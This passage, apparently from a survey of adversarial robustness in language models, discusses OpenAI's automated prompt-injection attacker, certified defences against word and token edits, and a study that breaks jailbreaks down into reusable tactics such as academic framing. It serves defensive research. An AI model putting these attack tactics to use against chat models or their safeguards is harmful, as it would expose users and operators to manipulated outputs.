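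At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained one attacker against a population of defenders at once, across many kinds of task. The training used about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker could alter one search result or a few unprotected files, and could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It received no reward for an attack that broke the rules. The defenders were rewarded both for resisting attacks and for finishing the user's task, so refusing everything was not a good strategy.

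The attacker generalized to goals and settings that were not in its training. On such scenarios from a public 2025 competition, it found more working attacks than the human competitors had. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026, and describes that model as its most robust to prompt injection up to that point.

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI had trained each new model since GPT-5.2 against an earlier, weaker version of GPT-Red. The stronger GPT-Red still found working attacks on all of these models up to GPT-5.5. The earlier training may well have made them harder to break, but it did not make them safe from the stronger attacker. Wallace and colleagues expect to keep training stronger attackers for each new model, and write that robustness "remains far from solved".

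## Can a list of training attacks ever be complete?

Each round of attack and training adds to the list of attacks a model has seen. Goyal and colleagues asked whether such a list could ever be complete. The answer depends on whether the list is meant to contain every altered text, every text that a stated set of changes can produce, or every kind of change.

### Every altered text

There are too many altered texts to list them all. By Yoo and Qi's formula, a twenty-word review with eight substitutes per word has $9^{20} - 1$ altered versions, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 385,000 years. An average IMDB review has 231 words and, with as many substitutes per word, about $10^{220}$ altered versions.

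A model doesn't need to see all of these versions if what it learns from some of them carries over to the rest. Take a classifier that gives each word a score, adds up the scores and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. The twenty-word review and its substitutes contain at most 180 different words, so training has to get at most 180 scores right. Picking the lowest-scoring word at each position gives the version with the lowest total. If that total is above zero, the classifier labels all $10^{19}$ versions positive.

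BERT processes words in context, so the substitutions that are worst individually need not make the worst combination. It also generalises from the examples it is trained on. On IMDB, training on at most 4,000 adversarial reviews per epoch generated by A2T sharply reduced A2T's success rate. The attack still succeeded sometimes, however, and learning from examples gives no way of knowing how many failures a better search would find.

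### Interval bounds

A certificate replaces the list with a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer to a given text. In the usual set for synonym attacks, as Bouri and Saoud describe it, each word may stay the same or be replaced by one of its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding, in any combination.

In 2019, two research groups applied a method called interval bound propagation to synonym swaps. It passes ranges of numbers through the model instead of single numbers. Suppose a classifier computes the score $2a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ come from the word vectors, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Over all permitted synonyms, $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $b$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The score is lowest when $a$ is as small as possible and $b$ as large as possible:

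$$2 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.1$$

No choice of synonyms can lower the score to zero, so the label stays positive. The calculation is just as short for ten million synonyms as for ten.

In a network with several layers, the ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose the first layer computes $u = 2a$ and $v = a + b$, and the second computes the score $u - v$. The score equals $a - b$, which is never below $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. But the method works layer by layer, so it combines the lowest $u$, 1.6, with the highest $v$, 1.7. This puts the lowest score at $-0.1$, and the method issues no certificate. In effect, it has used $a = 0.8$ to compute $u$ and $a = 1.2$ to compute $v$. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

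Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this reduces its accuracy. In Bouri and Saoud's experiments, accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 89.7% to 81.7% for a convolutional network and from 89.1% to 77.6% for a recurrent one. The set also excludes a word's ninth-nearest neighbour and any change to the number of words.

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It cannot exceed the accuracy under any attack that stays within the set. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB for their own method, but this is the convolutional network's accuracy under a single attack, PSO, and is not certified by a proof. The same network scored 76.3% under another attack, PWWS.

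### Voting over shortened texts

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtains certificates from a vote. The program makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with probability $p$, has the classifier label every copy, and outputs the most common label. The classifier trains on shortened texts, not adversarial examples, so the method needs no list of attacks.

The proof rests on the copies that an attacker cannot influence. Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ words. A copy that has lost all $r$ of them is the same whether it came from the original text or the altered one, and this happens with probability $p^r$. At most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes can therefore change. In the worst case they all move from the winning label to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if its lead is greater than $2(1 - p^r)$. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius, the number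 of edits that the certificate covers:

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{lead}}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a lead of 90 percentage points, the logarithm is about 5.7, so the radius is 5. Replacing a word is the most damaging edit in this calculation, so the radius also covers insertions, deletions and mixtures of these edits. A misspelling counts as replacing one word. Unlike a synonym list, this set therefore includes changes from several attack families at once.

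The lead in a vote can't exceed 100 points, so the deletion rate sets a maximum radius. The table gives that maximum, along with CERT-ED's accuracy (in per cent) and median radius on film reviews (IMDB) and on emails, which the model classifies as spam or not spam. Without voting, accuracy was 93.47% on the reviews and 98.02% on the emails.

| Words deleted | Highest possible radius | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: median radius | Emails: accuracy | Emails: median radius |
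|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 93.16 | 1 | 98.49 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 89.60 | 1 | 97.81 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 88.26 | 2 | 97.81 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 85.58 | 3 | 97.81 | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 68.02 | 6 | 84.19 | 25 |

Texts that the model misclassifies count as having a radius of zero, so a median of 2 means that certified accuracy on the reviews was at least 50% at two edits. Accuracy with no attack was 88.26%. On the emails, with the same deletion rate, certified accuracy was at least 50% at six edits. Spam usually contains telltale signs in many places, whereas the verdict of a film review may depend on a few words that are missing from most copies.

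These certificates are statistical. The program estimates the lead from 4,000 copies, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with text length, because long texts can lose more words and still make sense. On IMDB, the basic version keeps about 23 words of any review longer than average, so a 460-word review loses 95% of its words. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best rate for each group. The table gives the mean certified radius, then the percentage accuracy on unaltered text.

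| Texts | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 0.75 (58.6) | 0.99 (57.0) | 0.77 (56.2) |
| IMDB reviews | 2.35 (88.3) | 2.86 (88.0) | 2.77 (88.1) |
| Emails | 5.03 (97.8) | 6.25 (97.7) | 12.35 (96.9) |
| Reliable and unreliable news | 4.94 (98.2) | 5.65 (97.9) | 10.69 (95.1) |

AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius on emails and news but did little for reviews. On Yelp the median radius was zero, so at least half the reviews had no guaranteed protection against even one edit.

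Huang and colleagues also count the texts that each certificate covers. For AdaptDel+ on emails, the median is more than $10^{72}$. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, because each edit can bring in any of about 50,000 words, so the large count doesn't mean the list is complete. Just two edits to an average IMDB review allow about $10^{14}$ versions.

### Changes beyond the radius

According to Jin and colleagues' figures, TextFooler changes about 14 words in an IMDB review of average length, but CERT-ED's median certificate covers two. At every deletion rate in the table, the certificates for most reviews are also too small to cover an added ten-word sentence.

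Voting can still help beyond the radius, but without a guarantee. Huang and colleagues ran fresh attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset, with 90% of words deleted. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, first without voting and then with CERT-ED.

| Attack | Change | Reviews | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swaps words | 8.0 → 54.0 | 36.2 → 95.5 |
| BERT-Attack | Swaps words | 9.2 → 55.3 | 54.6 → 94.7 |
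| DeepWordBug | Alters characters | 30.0 → 49.9 | 80.2 → 94.3 |
| BAE-I | Inserts words | 28.1 → 71.1 | 94.8 → 94.9 |

CERT-ED improved accuracy against swapped words, altered characters and inserted words, although the model had trained on none of these attacks. Part of the gain may come from weak searches, since a near-unanimous vote gives the attacker little guidance, as with SAFER. Huang and colleagues also stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure.

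Some texts within the radius should have a different label. Suppose a classifier has a certificate for two edits on the review "The film was good". Inserting "not" takes one edit, so the certificate guarantees that the model will call "The film was not good" positive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change what a text means, and in *AdaptDel* they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. A larger radius is therefore not always better. The ideal set would contain every text with the same correct label and no others, but software can't reliably identify such texts.

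### Certificates for chat models

For a chat model, the answer to protect is the refusal. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens of a request from the model and take a majority vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker changes $r$ of the request's $N$ tokens and the model sees $k$ of them, the probability that it sees none of the changed ones is

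$$\binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If one token is changed and the model sees 70% of the request, the changed token is absent from 30% of the votes and can influence the other 70%, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous refusal. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report an average certified radius of about 14.6 tokens at this setting. The discrepancy arises because their theorem doesn't match their proof. For a single changed token, the theorem requires a lead of only 40 percentage points, but the proof requires more than 140, which is impossible, so their certified figures are not guarantees.

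Showing the model 10% of each request would allow a valid certificate for about six changed tokens. But at that setting, the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. The calculation also assumes that the original and changed requests have the same length, so it doesn't cover the strings that GCG adds.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in many copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. The success rates of GCG and PAIR fell exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping straight to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that a jailbreak fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. This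 assumption is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ has to be measured on known attacks, and a new kind of jailbreak might survive more changes than GCG or PAIR.

The number of edits is also the wrong measure for many attacks on chat models, since a paraphrase or a translation can change every word. Hu and colleagues' bound covers natural rewordings, but only on average and only if their text generator closely matches real language.

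### Do new jailbreaks reuse old skills?

It might still be possible to list the techniques behind the attack texts. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is a reusable tactic, such as passing off a harmful request as academic research. Two separately published attacks, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, both use this tactic.

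The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* outlines how the researchers tested this:

1. They gathered jailbreaks from 32 papers that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024.
2. An automated pipeline took harmful requests together with their jailbreak versions and extracted the skills involved, 16,901 in all.
3. They divided the attacks at 15 August 2024 and compressed the skills from the earlier ones into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives. Language models wrote the descriptions.
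4. They tried to rebuild each skill from the later attacks out of a few primitives.

Sparse dictionary learning, the general technique behind the last two steps, approximates each item $s$ as a weighted sum of dictionary entries $d_i$,

$$s \approx \sum_i w_i d_i$$

with most of the weights $w_i$ equal to zero. If a new skill were mostly academic framing with some role-play, for instance, those two entries would have large weights and nearly all the others would have none.

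The project page gives the compression as about 35 times, but 16,901 divided by 397 is nearly 43. The figures would agree if the dictionary were built only from skills that predate the cut-off and there were about 14,000 of them.

Rebuilding a later skill took five to seven primitives on average. As the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, its score for explaining later skills rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They take this as a sign that new attacks introduce less and less new material.

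### Training on combinations

Even with a complete dictionary, a model could not train on every attack, because 397 primitives can form about 80 billion sets of five. As with synonyms, the model would have to generalise from a small sample of them.

Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), a method from Dabas and colleagues, rewrites harmful requests using several primitives at once and trains the model to resist the rewritten requests. One example combines a request for executable code with a story that invokes authority.

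In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, ASCoT made the models' responses to unseen attacks less harmful, including attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, while over-refusal stayed low. An open-weight model trained this way resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and refused harmless requests about as often.

Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more data alone did not. Combining more skills in each training prompt also helped against elaborate attacks. This agrees with the results for Bespalov and colleagues' toxicity filter, which resisted a new combination of mostly familiar parts.

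### How far the reconstructions can be trusted

The dictionary's descriptions may be broad enough to fit almost anything. If one primitive amounts to "disguise the purpose of the request", it will help to explain nearly any jailbreak, including one that works in a new way. A good control would be to use the dictionary to rebuild techniques unrelated to jailbreaks, such as those of advertising. If they scored nearly as well as the later attacks, the high scores would be weak evidence about jailbreaks. The plateau is also ambiguous, because scores stop rising when a method reaches the limit of what it can describe.

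The sample is also biased towards the hypothesis. Researchers read each other's papers and borrow each other's prompts, so published attacks should overlap more than attacks in general. People who break chat models for profit have good reason not to publish. The test period was also short, with only about three and a half months between the cut-off and the end of the sample, and work on some later papers had probably begun before the cut-off.

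Describing an attack is also not enough to stop it. Jia and Liang's two distracting-sentence attacks would have the same description, but training on the first gave almost no protection against the second. The model would still fail on the second attack even if a dictionary could rebuild it perfectly from the first.

Dabas and colleagues support their approach with reconstruction and, more convincingly, with ASCoT's results against unseen attacks. They say that new jailbreaks are "largely" recombinations, which leaves room for exceptions, and an attacker may need only one. A harder test would give skilled attackers the dictionary and the trained model, and reward them for finding a jailbreak that the primitives cannot explain. In OpenAI's repeated rounds, a stronger attacker still broke models that had trained against a weaker one, which is a reason for caution.

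A dictionary that covered every skill in use today could also become incomplete as models gain abilities. A request in cipher works only on a model that can read the cipher, and indirect prompt injection became possible only when chat models began to read emails and documents for their users.
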